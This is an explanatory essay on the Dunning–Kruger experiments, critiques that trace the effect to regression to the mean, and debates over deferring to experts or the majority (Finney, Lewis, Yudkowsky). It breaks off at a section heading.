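# The Dunning–Kruger effect as an argument for deference, and its use in disputes about AI

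## What did Dunning and Kruger find, and how much does feeling competent tell you?

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overrate how well they did. People who do very well often underrate their standing. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described the pattern in 1999, when both worked at Cornell University, and the name is now common in everyday speech, usually as an insult. Some writers also suggest that if unskilled people cannot tell that they are unskilled, most people should defer to experts. The strength of that argument depends partly on how much evidence feeling competent gives of being competent, which can be roughly estimated in numbers.

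### The 1999 experiments

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning reported four studies of Cornell undergraduates. In the humour study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings tracked those of professional comedians. The students then guessed their own percentile among Cornell students, from 0 (the bottom) to 99 (the top), with 50 as average.

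The later studies used tests with definite right answers. In these, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission guide, 84 answered 20 grammar questions, and 140 attempted ten "Wason selection" problems, puzzles that involve picking which cards to turn over to test a rule. These students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

Kruger and Dunning then sorted the students into quarters by score. On humour, the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average and placed themselves at the 58th, while the top quarter placed themselves below their true rank. The other tests gave much the same picture when students guessed how their test score ranked:

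| Test | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: guess | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Wason problems | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The bottom quarter overestimated their scores as well as their rank. On the Wason problems, they believed they had solved an average of 5.5 out of ten, but they had solved 0.3.

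On every test in the table, the top quarter guessed a higher rank than the bottom quarter did, contrary to a popular version of the effect in which the worst performers rate themselves above the best. Confidence rose with skill, but much less than actual rank did. The nearest thing to an exception is the number of logic questions students thought they had answered correctly. The bottom quarter guessed 14.2 and the top quarter 14.0, but those groups had only 11 and 13 people.

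By "incompetent," Kruger and Dunning meant less competent than one's peers at a specific thing. They didn't claim that such people would do badly at anything else, so it is also a misreading to treat the effect as a claim about stupid people. Someone who is bad at grammar may be good at logic. Dunning made the same point in an October 2025 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where he said that "the fool is each and every one of us" (transcript in Patton and Dunning 2026, *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*).

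Kruger and Dunning did not expect the effect in every domain. Most people know they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs, because no plausible answer comes to mind. A bad golfer may know that they play badly, because they understand the game and can see where the ball went. Later work by Carmen Sanchez and Dunning, summarised in APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, suggests that complete beginners are not overconfident but become so after a little experience.

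### Why the unskilled might not notice

Kruger and Dunning argue that in many fields, people need the same skill to do well and to see that they have done badly. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it, then reread the sentence and find nothing wrong. This is called the metacognitive explanation of the effect, because psychologists call the ability to judge one's own thinking metacognition.

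Two of the experiments tested this account directly. Several weeks after the grammar test, the researchers invited the bottom and top quarters back to grade five other students' papers. The grades that top scorers gave correlated 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for bottom scorers. After grading the papers, the top scorers raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did. The bottom scorers did not lower their estimates, although they had also graded other students' papers.

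In the Wason study, half the students spent about ten minutes on a training packet on how to solve such problems, and half did an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their original answers. Among bottom scorers, the trained group lowered their estimate of how many problems they had gotten right from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained group raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

The training result is good evidence that skill helps people judge their own work. It is weaker evidence that a lack of skill explains the whole pattern in the table, because a more ordinary cause could produce most of that pattern.

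### How noise and flattery draw the same graph

Regression to the mean occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. People selected for being extreme on one will, on average, be less extreme on the other. If students' guesses about their rank are noisy, the worst and best scorers will both, on average, guess ranks nearer the middle than their true ones, even if neither group is especially bad at judging its own ability.

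Regression alone would make the bottom and top quarters err by about the same amount. In their defence, Kruger and Dunning pointed out that their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as their top quarter. But people also tend to rate themselves above average at most things, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. In the humour study, the average guess was the 66th percentile, though the true average has to be the 50th. When everyone's guesses shift upward, the error grows at the bottom and shrinks at the top.

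Suppose people's guesses of their percentile rank average 66, have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 21 points, and correlate 0.29 with true rank. True percentiles have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so each extra point of true rank raises the expected guess by 0.29 × 21/29, or about 0.21 points. The bottom quarter sits on average 37.5 points below the middle, so its average guess should be about 66 − 8 = 58. The top quarter's should be about 74. The bottom quarter's guesses would then be about 45 points too high and the top quarter's 13 or 14 points too low. This is close to the 1999 results, and the calculation doesn't depend on poor performers being worse than others at judging themselves.

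So a graph of four quarters cannot establish whether poor performers are especially bad at judging their own ability. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed two finer tests in 2020. If poor performers are especially bad at this, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the general trend, or the trend should curve. Gignac and Zajenkowski found neither pattern in 929 people who took an intelligence test and rated their own intelligence. The correlation between measured intelligence and the size of the scatter was −0.05, and a straight line fitted the data well. They concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

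Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, found a weakness in how the researchers converted self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes running from low to high intelligence, and the researchers treated each box as a step of five IQ points. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which is the 99th percentile. A person who ticks box 20 of 25 more likely means around the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. The conversion therefore exaggerates overrating at the top and hides it at the bottom, which would erase the difference Gignac and Zajenkowski were looking for. Hiller had not rerun the data and admits that reading the boxes as percentiles is also an assumption. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, has since settled on a view close to that of the earlier Gignac and Zajenkowski paper, that the effect has a negligible influence on a limited segment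 of the population.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, avoided the conversion problem by asking people for their raw scores. They repeated the grammar and logic studies online with 3,515 and 3,543 participants, enough to look at every score separately instead of at quarters. They then compared two mathematical models. In both, people start with a prior belief about their ability and adjust it according to how well they think each answer went. If *p* is the chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of *believing* one has answered correctly is

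(1 − ε) × *p* + ε × (1 − *p*)

where ε is the chance of misjudging one's own answer: 0 for perfect insight, 0.5 for a coin toss. One model gives everybody the same ε. The other lets ε fall as the score rises, which is Kruger and Dunning's account in algebraic form. Both produce overrating at the bottom, since a sensible person with unclear evidence stays near the prior belief.

The model with a varying ε did clearly better on both the logic and grammar tests. In the best fit for logic, ε ran from 0.50 for someone with no correct answers down to 0.35 for a perfect score; for grammar it ran from 0.45 to 0.35. Poor performers did seem worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but in this model even the best performers are rather bad at it. Letting ε vary also barely helps predict what any particular person will say, since it cut the total squared error of the predictions by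 only 1.0 percent for grammar and 1.6 percent for logic.

### Dunning's reply, and the chess players

In the October 2025 talk, Dunning responded to the artefact objection in an aside, saying that critics tend not to realise there is an established literature on how to correct for the problem. He had answered at greater length in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022). One study he cites grouped economics students by their grades in earlier courses rather than by the exam whose result they were estimating, so bad luck on that exam could not put a student in the bottom group. The effect was somewhat smaller but still present.

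Measuring skill on a separate set of trials removes only part of the noise. As McIntosh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Skill and self-knowledge*, it deals with error in the performance measure but not with noise in people's self-estimates. They also used separate trials and found that less skilled people overrated themselves more, but differences in metacognition played a negligible part in the pattern. This is in tension with the result of Jansen and colleagues. The most likely reading is that poor performers are somewhat worse at judging their own performance, at least on some tasks, and that this accounts for a modest share of the pattern in Dunning and Kruger's graph.

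Dunning's better argument is that the misjudgments exist whatever causes them. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics rotation, those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam expected, on average, to get a B−. That misjudgment matters for their future patients whether or not it results from regression to the mean.

In the talk, Dunning also cited a new study of chess players, who get constant and exact feedback. Heck, Benjamin, Simons and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 tournament players with an average of almost 19 years' experience. A player's Elo rating is computed from their results and predicts how they will score against other rated players. On average, the players put their true ability 89 points above their rating, which means they expected to outscore an equally rated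 opponent by nearly two to one. Dunning gave the gap as "up to 180 points on average", which is too high.

Low-rated players overrated themselves most, and top players rated themselves about right. A year later, only 11.3 percent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed, so a lag between improvement and ratings seems unlikely to explain most of the overconfidence. Regression to the mean cannot explain why players overrated themselves on average, because it pulls the extremes toward the middle without moving everyone upward. It could still account for some of the difference between weak and strong players.

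### What a self-rating is worth

The correlation between self-rated and measured ability is a useful guide to how far to trust a feeling of competence. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses, covering students, employees and athletes among others, and found an average correlation of 0.29. The figures ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as reading faces, where people seldom learn whether they were right, to 0.63 for language competence, where they get constant feedback. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32.

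To turn a correlation into a probability, put ability and self-rating on scales where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and assume that together they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation *r*. Among people whose self-rating is one standard deviation above average, ability then has an average of *r* and a variance of 1 − *r*². The chance that such a person is above average in ability is

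Φ(*r* / √(1 − *r*²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve lying below a point. For *r* = 0.29 the fraction is 0.29/0.957, or 0.303, and Φ(0.303) is 0.62. The same formula covers other cases, including a good test on which someone scores equally far above average:

| Evidence, one standard deviation above average | Correlation with ability | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|
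| Self-rating, nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 54% |
| Self-rating, highly complex tasks | 0.20 | 58% |
| Self-rating, average over all fields | 0.29 | 62% |
| Self-rating, corrected for measurement error | 0.35 | 65% |
| Self-rating, competence in a language | 0.63 | 79% |
| A good test | 0.70 | 84% |

Without any evidence, the chance is 50 percent. Feeling distinctly more competent than other people feel raises it to 62 percent, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. The test gives odds of about 5 to 1, so the feeling is weak evidence but not worthless.

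This calculation does not depend on the cause of the Dunning–Kruger effect. Self-ratings correlate with ability at only about 0.29, whether because everyone's are noisy or because the unskilled cannot see their own mistakes. If Jansen and colleagues are right, the relation is slightly curved and the normal model is slightly off, but not by enough to make self-ratings either useless or good.

Other assumptions matter more. The model treats the person as a random member of the group about whom we know nothing else, but a degree in the subject or a string of failed predictions would change the starting odds. It also uses an average correlation across many fields, although the table shows how much fields differ.

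"One standard deviation above average" here means above the average *self-rating*. In the humour study, the typical student rated their own ability at the 66th percentile. So a student who felt somewhat better than most at spotting a good joke had given the average answer, and on this model had a 50 percent chance of being right.

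## Does the effect give you a reason to defer to experts or the majority?

If feeling competent is only weak evidence of competence, perhaps people should rely less on their own opinions and more on other people's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who rejects this reasoning, describes it in *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He quotes the unnamed head of an organisation in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. This person finds it helpful to admit unpleasant facts in advance, such as that they have a 50 percent chance of being less talented than average overall, and that they will be wrong about half the time on questions that divide experts.

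Just after this, Yudkowsky brings up the Dunning–Kruger effect in what reads as his own paraphrase of the position he is attacking. On this view, the 1999 results show that a person's sense of their own skill is only weak evidence of how skilled they are, so it would be more prudent to go back to the base rate, a 50 percent chance of being below average.

With the conclusion about deference added, the whole argument is:

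1. Unskilled people often feel skilled.
2. So my feeling of skill cannot tell me whether I am skilled or unskilled.
3. I should therefore start from the base rate, on which I am as likely to be below average as above it.
4. That gives me no good reason to prefer my opinion to other people's.
5. So I should defer to the experts, or to the majority.

Step 2 is too strong, because the feeling carries a little information, but weakening it barely changes the argument. The larger gap is between steps 4 and 5. Doubting my own judgment lowers my confidence in my opinion without raising my confidence in anyone else's. The base rate applies to each member of the majority as much as to me, so having no opinion would be as consistent as deferring to them. Choosing an expert also takes skill. In Kruger and Dunning's grammar study, the students who did badly were also worse at grading other people's papers.

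To get to step 5, I need a separate reason to think that the people I defer to are more reliable than I am.

### Finney's case for the majority

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, the software developer Hal Finney proposes that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than his own judgment. If people's opinions form a bell curve and the truth lies somewhat to the right of the peak, some people are closer to the truth than the average opinion is, but always fewer than half. The half of people to the left of the peak are further away, and so is anyone who overshoots the truth by more than the average falls short of it.

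If the truth is *d* standard deviations from the average opinion, the share of people who would do better to keep their own view is Φ(2*d*) − 0.5, where Φ again gives the area under a standard normal curve. This share is 8 percent for *d* = 0.1, 34 percent for *d* = 0.5, and 48 percent for *d* = 1. Even when the average is badly wrong, just over half of people would gain by adopting it.

None of this depends on the Dunning–Kruger effect. Overconfidence matters when people ask whether they belong to the minority who should keep their own view. Since people tend to overrate their own opinions, Finney thinks finding your own view sound is not enough to justify rejecting the majority view. He treats it as a default that you should abandon only for "good and convincing reasons".

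The bell curve suits questions with a numerical answer. It is less useful for yes-or-no questions, where 70 percent of people may believe something false and the other 30 percent would become wrong by deferring to them. It is also unclear whether to use a linear or geometric average, a problem raised in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, a reply to Finney. If one person gives a claim a 50 percent chance and another gives it 99 percent, the linear average is 74.5 percent, while the geometric average of their odds corresponds to about 91 percent.

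### Lewis's symmetry argument

Gregory Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, defends a more demanding rule in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right on a question, and an epistemic superior is someone more likely to be. Lewis argues that in almost all cases, the probability you give to a claim (your credence) should come from the balance of opinion among your peers and superiors. He thinks your own opinion should count for no more than that of any other peer.

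Lewis's main example involves two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They discuss it until each knows all of the other's reasons, but Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, hears their numbers. He knows that the two peers are equally reliable and has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable. Lewis thinks they should move to 0.6 as well, because the right credence on a given body of evidence should not depend on who is assessing it.

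A common way to score a credence is by its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the midpoint scores 0.16. If it is not an oak, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the midpoint scores 0.36. Either way, the midpoint does 0.04 better than picking one of them at random would on average. Adam can reliably beat the midpoint only if he can tell when he is the better judge.

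Lewis argues that Adam still uses what he knows about the tree when he averages, because his 0.8 already reflects all of it. If he averages to 0.6 and then moves back toward 0.8 because the leaf shapes look so convincing, he counts the evidence from the leaves twice.

Lewis admits that simple averaging is not exactly right and borrows a counterexample from Finney. Two people estimate the probability that two hidden coins both came up heads. Each sees a different coin, and each reports one half. The average is one half, but they can now be certain that both coins came up heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. Averaging works best when people disagree about evidence they share, as Adam and Beatrice do. When they have different evidence, the average can differ from what their combined evidence supports.

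### "How are you better?"

When two people disagree and one is the better judge, the compromise should be closer to that person's view. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds practically nothing once you have read the clock. His rule of thumb is to find the people most likely to know about a question and believe what they agree on. If they don't agree, you should have little confidence in any answer. For example, someone who has studied macroeconomics for several months shouldn't side firmly with one school, since economists who have studied it for years remain divided.

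The Dunning–Kruger effect appears only once in Lewis's essay, in a passage about people who think a well-known point refutes the experts. Lewis's example is an argument from introductory economics that can look decisive to a student: employers may fire workers whose labour is worth less than the minimum wage. Lewis cites a poll of 38 American economists who were fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce low-skill employment, and who leaned in favour of one overall. These economists all know the introductory argument, so they probably know other relevant things too. Lewis writes that a person who announces that the argument settles the matter is more often showing the Dunning–Kruger effect by overestimating their own understanding.

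His main argument does not depend on the effect. If Adam and Beatrice had perfect insight into their own abilities, they would still be peers, and 0.6 would still be the better bet. The effect matters earlier, when Adam decides whether Beatrice is his peer. If he overrates himself, he may wrongly think she is less able and see no reason to change his estimate.

People often justify this by pointing to something wrong with the experts. Lewis asks these critics, "How are you better?" If the experts have a poor record of prediction, the critic needs a better one. If ideology biases professional economists, it may bias amateurs just as much, and the professionals still know more. A bias that affects only the experts may also be too small to cancel their advantages. For instance, drug companies want favourable results, but those are easier to get with a drug that works. And a critic who knows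 better than academic philosophers may still know less than thoughtful people outside universities who have studied the same question.

Lewis suggests that people who believe they have new evidence make it public and see whether the experts change their minds. In a footnote, he passes on a suggestion for testing this with a bet. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case, and the sceptic pays the fee only if the expert moves significantly toward it.

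These are good tests, but Lewis's estimate of how often contrarians fail them is only his impression, and he gives no count. He says that people with a reputation for being correct contrarians seem to be right more often than chance but less than half the time.

### When the experts share their mistakes

Lewis also argues from the benefits of averaging noisy judgments. If many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, their average is usually closer to the true number than nearly all the individual guesses, because the high and low guesses partly cancel out. Averaging *n* independent guesses divides the typical error of a single guess by √*n*, so ten guesses cut it to about a third and a hundred cut it to a tenth.

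But this calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. Experts read the same textbooks, use the same data and listen to one another. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of the average, as a fraction of one person's error, is

√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

| Number of guesses | Independent errors | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 81% | 89% |
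| 10 | 32% | 61% | 80% |
| 100 | 10% | 55% | 78% |
| No limit | 0% | 55% | 77% |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred guesses are worth about three independent ones, and adding more people barely helps. The group still does much better than a typical member, so an ordinary member has no reason to ignore the group. But the correlation does undermine the idea that your own view should always count as only one vote. Suppose an outsider is as accurate as any one of the hundred experts but makes unrelated mistakes. The most accurate weighted average would give the outsider's view about 23 percent of the weight, rather than the 1 percent or so it would get as an equal vote. If the outsider's typical error is twice as large, the weight falls to about 7 percent. These weights are too high for many amateurs, who get their ideas from the same few books and blogs as one another.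 Lewis does allow for shared sources elsewhere. For example, he discounts the popularity of belief in God because believers did not reach it independently.

Deference also makes the problem worse. Lewis imagines that Beatrice moves her judgment from 0.4 to 0.6 out of modesty, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, then averages his view with theirs and gets 0.6, although the three original judgments average 0.53. Beatrice's new judgment was already half Adam's, so Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times. In a larger group, people could settle on a view that few of them would have reached alone.

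Lewis's remedy is to keep two credences, one "by my lights", based on your own reading of the arguments, and one all things considered, which also takes account of what everyone else thinks. You report the first, so that other people can average it, and act on the second. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) had already noted that there was no good term for the belief a person would hold before deferring, and suggested that this belief was arguably the more useful one to know.

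Lewis uses the same split to answer the worry that if everyone adopted the consensus, nobody would find out where it was wrong. He says a researcher can build a theory, argue for it in public and spend years on it while thinking it is probably mistaken, because a community of such people has a good chance of finding something. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own views on monetary policy but says a dictator should follow the consensus.

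This answers the logical worry but leaves a psychological one, which is that many people may be unable to spend their careers on an idea they expect to fail. Lewis concedes that good research may require overconfidence, and says that if so, communities should try to limit the damage it does instead of celebrating it.

### Choosing the experts

To defer to the experts on a question, you first have to decide who they are. Lewis discusses an example from the early 1940s, when one could have asked whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, but the physicists working on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project would have said yes.

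Lewis suggests checking whether the two groups had talked and, if so, which one had changed its mind. Failing that, one could ask what a third party with access to both had decided, as the American and German governments did when they acted on the physicists' view. This works well in hindsight, but the Manhattan Project was secret, so an outsider in 1943 could not have learned what its physicists thought or what the government had concluded from it. They would have had to notice that the question was really about atomic nuclei, which requires some physics.

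Lewis acknowledges that the exercise starts to look like an inside view, a judgment based on the details of the case, and that so many adjustable choices make strong modesty work less well. He considers a compromise in which people use their own judgment to work out which considerations matter and defer to the relevant experts on each. For example, astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration space travel would need, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it.

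A related objection concerns which reasons people may use to pick their peers. Suppose two doctors with equally good records disagree about a treatment, and one explains that it works because of the phase of the moon. It would be odd to keep treating them as equally reliable on this treatment. Yet the reason for trusting that doctor less is object-level, meaning that it concerns the treatment itself. If such reasons can change who counts as a peer, a person's own reading of the arguments matters more than strong modesty seems to allow.

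The danger is that anyone can reason this way. A crank who thinks every mathematician has made an elementary error could stop counting any of them as peers. One safeguard is to check whether other competent people, including some who accept the expert's conclusion, also see the mistake. This makes the reasoning harder to abuse, but you still have to judge the arguments.

Lewis accepts that there is no pure outside view, since everyone needs some starting beliefs about what makes a person reliable. Those beliefs can matter a lot. For example, he puts the chance that cold fusion has ever occurred at about 1 in 100,000, partly because its researchers look to him like renegades with poor judgment. It is hard to see how anyone could form that opinion of them without some opinion of their physics.

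### Is modesty a modest view?

Few philosophers who study disagreement accept a rule as strong as Lewis's, so if he should defer to experts, he should apparently defer to these philosophers and give up his rule.

Lewis first replies that his opponents may be defending a person's right to stand firm rather than claiming that standing firm is more accurate. He also points out that many theories, including milder rules about disagreement, have trouble when applied to themselves. He finally proposes that people be modest about everything except the rules of modesty, which he admits is inelegant.

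A rule can produce accurate beliefs even if it doesn't support its own use, so the objection doesn't show that modesty fails. But by exempting modesty from itself, Lewis lets his own reading of the arguments outweigh expert opinion on one difficult philosophical question, and he needs a reason not to do the same on others. Finney's reason is that an overconfident person would be unlikely to favour giving up their own judgment, so overconfidence probably doesn't explain why he favours it. But many other errors could explain it, and people with unusual opinions on other subjects could give similar excuses.

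### Dunning on doing your own research

Dunning has applied the effect to people who try to settle expert questions for themselves. In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) take that internet slogan to mean answering a question without depending on other people's answers, and they argue that nobody can do this entirely. Competent researchers rely on what they call scaffolding, such as teachers, practice, tools and feedback, and beginners often don't realise that they need it.

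They cite Sanchez and Dunning's work on beginners as evidence. Participants acted as doctors and diagnosed patients from symptoms that were useful but imperfect signs of illness. They became overconfident after only a few diagnoses.

Further research may not correct a beginner's mistakes. In the nineteenth century, Pierre Wantzel proved that no general method can divide an angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Amateurs have since spent decades working on attempted solutions and trying to persuade mathematicians that Wantzel was wrong.

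Even so, Ballantyne and colleagues say explicitly that they are not telling people to stop. They recommend "humble inquiry", which means asking whether you are competent to answer a question and then acting on the result. That could mean deferring to experts, getting some training, or going ahead carefully. Ballantyne's coauthors include one of the psychologists who discovered the effect, and their conclusion is much weaker than Finney's or Lewis's.

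The advice is somewhat circular, because people who misjudge their competence will also tend to misjudge whether they are competent to proceed. The paper acknowledges that asking the question is not enough, and that some skilled people will doubt themselves too much. It probably helps to ask instead about things that don't depend on a feeling, such as whether you have had any training in the subject and whether you normally find out when you are wrong.

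The philosopher Neil Levy takes a position closer to Lewis's in *Do your own research!* (2022). He argues that accepting expert testimony is a far more reliable way to reach the truth than lay research, but that lay research can still improve a person's understanding. He therefore recommends doing research to explore a subject, not to decide what is true, which is much like forming your own view without acting on it.

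In a newspaper article about the slogan, Ballantyne and Dunning say that experts also have a responsibility to show that they are trustworthy and to listen seriously to objections. This is relevant to the gap between steps 4 and 5, because a novice's self-doubt is not evidence that any particular expert deserves trust.

To trace the slogan's origin, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning first wrote to researchers who study conspiracy groups and to Michael Gordin, a historian of science, and then searched for it themselves. The earliest source they found was Milton William Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist, though they allow that someone else may have used the slogan first.

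## Why does Yudkowsky reject the argument, and does the rejection succeed?

The argument for deference uses the fact that people often feel more skilled than they are to advise a particular person to defer. Yudkowsky thinks this inference is mistaken. A particular person usually knows much more about themselves than that they feel skilled, and in *Inadequate Equilibria* he argues that they should use all of it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats self-doubt as enough reason to defer, but a weaker one to Lewis, who also lets people use what they know about who is reliable.

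### Using all the evidence

One argument for modesty comes from a 1976 theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. He proved that two ideal reasoners who start with the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their disagreement is common knowledge, meaning that each knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson later extended the result to weaker assumptions. So if two people understand each other's positions and still disagree, it can seem that both should move toward agreement.

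Yudkowsky replies that ideal reasoners agree because each follows the evidence, including the other's opinion, and not because they aim to agree. Similarly, someone who knew everything would give almost every claim a probability near 0 or 1, but pushing probabilities to the extremes doesn't make anyone more knowledgeable.

The evidence also includes facts about one's own reasoning. A person may have studied which techniques reduce bias, practised putting numbers on predictions, and checked how often those predictions came true. Yudkowsky complains that modest people simplify all this to "I use a way of reasoning that I think is good" and then ask how well people who think that usually do.

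A high score on a good test is much stronger evidence of ability than an equally strong feeling of competence. Someone who has the score but relies only on the feeling therefore ignores most of their evidence about their ability.

### Rule M

People who hold the modest view have seldom formalised it, so Yudkowsky does so in what he calls Rule M. Under this rule, each member of a broad class should assume that they are as fallible as the average member, whatever smaller group they belong to. One such class is everyone who believes that their own way of reasoning is better than average. Some of them trust the Bible, some the words of Mohammed, and some Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and most think that they are an exception.

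Yudkowsky argues that the argument leads to absurd results. People who are dreaming often believe they are awake. By that reasoning, if people are asleep for a third of the time they believe they are awake, you should think there is a one-third chance that you are asleep now. One third is too high, because people don't dream all night. With 16 waking hours and two hours of dreaming, the chance would be 2/18, or about 11 percent, which is almost as absurd.

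Another example is the first superintelligent AI, which under Rule M should conclude that it is a patient in a psychiatric ward. Many such patients have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human, and all of them have been wrong. The AI would have detailed memories of its engineers and its training, but a patient could claim such memories too.

Another example comes from a conversation with an advocate of modesty, who had suggested that we think of our brains as receivers handed out at random, with no reason to expect our own to be better than average. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't then believe in God, since most people do. "Just no," he replied. But anyone who gives that answer is trusting their own judgment over the majority's, and needs to explain why other people may not do the same on other subjects.

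The sleep example makes it fairly clear that Rule M fails by excluding strong evidence along with weak evidence. Evidence matters to the extent that people have it more often when they are right than when they are wrong. Steady, consistent experience is much more common in waking life than in dreams, so it counts, even if a dreamer might claim to have it. (A reader on LessWrong, the rationality forum that Yudkowsky founded, objected that they had once made this argument in a dream.) A sense of having good reasons counts for little because it is common among cranks and experts alike.

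Lewis probably doesn't accept Rule M. He asks critics of the experts, "How are you better?", which allows them to offer the specific evidence that Rule M excludes. The example of God isn't much of a problem for his view either, because he doesn't count believers as independent witnesses. The example is a bigger problem for Finney, who defaults to the majority view.

Another LessWrong reader argued that people who advocate modesty rarely apply it to everything. They recommend it to certain people on certain questions, so they can exempt belief in God without contradicting themselves. That seems right, but they still need their own judgment to decide which people and questions to include.

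### "A crackpot could say the same"

Modest people often object that a crank would defend himself in the same way. One person asked Yudkowsky, "But then what do you say to the Republican?" He answers with Flon's law, a programmers' saying that there will never be a programming language in which it is the least bit difficult to write bad code. Likewise, people can misuse any advice about reasoning, and a crank can ignore advice to be modest.

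Still, programmers make more mistakes in some languages than in others, and the same may be true of rules for reasoning. "Trust your own reading once you have studied the subject" probably leads more people astray than "find out what the specialists think". Restraining other people is also only part of the problem, because some of Yudkowsky's readers are cranks themselves and need a way to find out. His best advice to them is a motto from later in the book, to try to make sure that "you'd arrive at different beliefs in different worlds".

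Many philosophers would agree with Yudkowsky that rationality requires people to be "immodest", which means taking their own standards of reasoning to be among the best available for reaching the truth. Daoust notes in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that they argue this because using standards you distrust looks incoherent. But he thinks modesty is permissible in some groups, such as juries, where people with limited abilities work together.

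### When Yudkowsky does defer

Yudkowsky once disagreed with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they have already spent and cannot get back. He wanted to write a careful script for local discussion groups. Salamon wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a lesson and see what happened. She understood his reasons and still disagreed, but he went ahead anyway. The script took two months to write and failed badly.

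Yudkowsky already knew that Salamon was often right, but he was surprised that she was right when his usual way of judging who was thinking more clearly had favoured him. He now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard him out. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly, occasionally reconsidering an idea he thinks unpromising because Bostrom still takes it seriously.

Yudkowsky's position is close to what Lewis recommends for peers, but they start from different defaults. Lewis thinks you need a reason to give your own view more weight than another informed person's, while Yudkowsky needs evidence about the other person before he stops trusting his own judgment of who is more reliable.

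He adds that the usual rules of modesty would have failed here, because at the time an outsider would have thought him the more accomplished teacher of rationality. A LessWrong reader replied that neither of them would have impressed an outsider, and that the modest thing was to ask an experienced teacher.

### Would anyone have fixed the mistake?

Yudkowsky's alternative to modesty is to ask whether anyone had both the power and the incentive to correct the supposed mistake. Suppose Microsoft's shares were obviously too cheap. Anyone who noticed could buy some, which would push the price up. Thousands of highly paid people with powerful computers search for such opportunities. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't believe that he or his readers can predict a 5 percent move in Microsoft's price over the next two months, and he thinks anyone who seems to see one coming should doubt themselves.

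He contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating far too little money. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Outsiders who saw the mistake could not profit from it, because share prices already reflected it, and their trading would not have changed the policy. The mistake could therefore last for years even though many people knew about it. Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure "inadequacy".

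He reasons about medicine the same way. His wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a form of winter depression, and a standard light box had not helped. He could find no study of much brighter light. He spent about $600 and put up 130 bulbs rather than assume that doctors had ruled it out. He reports in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that her symptoms mostly went away that winter. This is one patient with no comparison group, and he doesn't expect the treatment to work reliably, but it was cheap to try.

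Studying the incentives can show you that a mistake could survive, but not that you have found one. Yudkowsky himself says it would not have been surprising if the Bank of Japan had been competent. Discussing his own essay, Lewis split Yudkowsky's position into two claims: that a sensible outsider can do better than the experts in a fair number of cases, and that outsiders can reliably identify those cases. The second is much harder to show. The researcher Carl Shulman credits Yudkowsky with some striking successes, but thinks he overestimates how often institutions are dysfunctional and should look harder for good reasons behind what they do.

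### Checking the Japanese example

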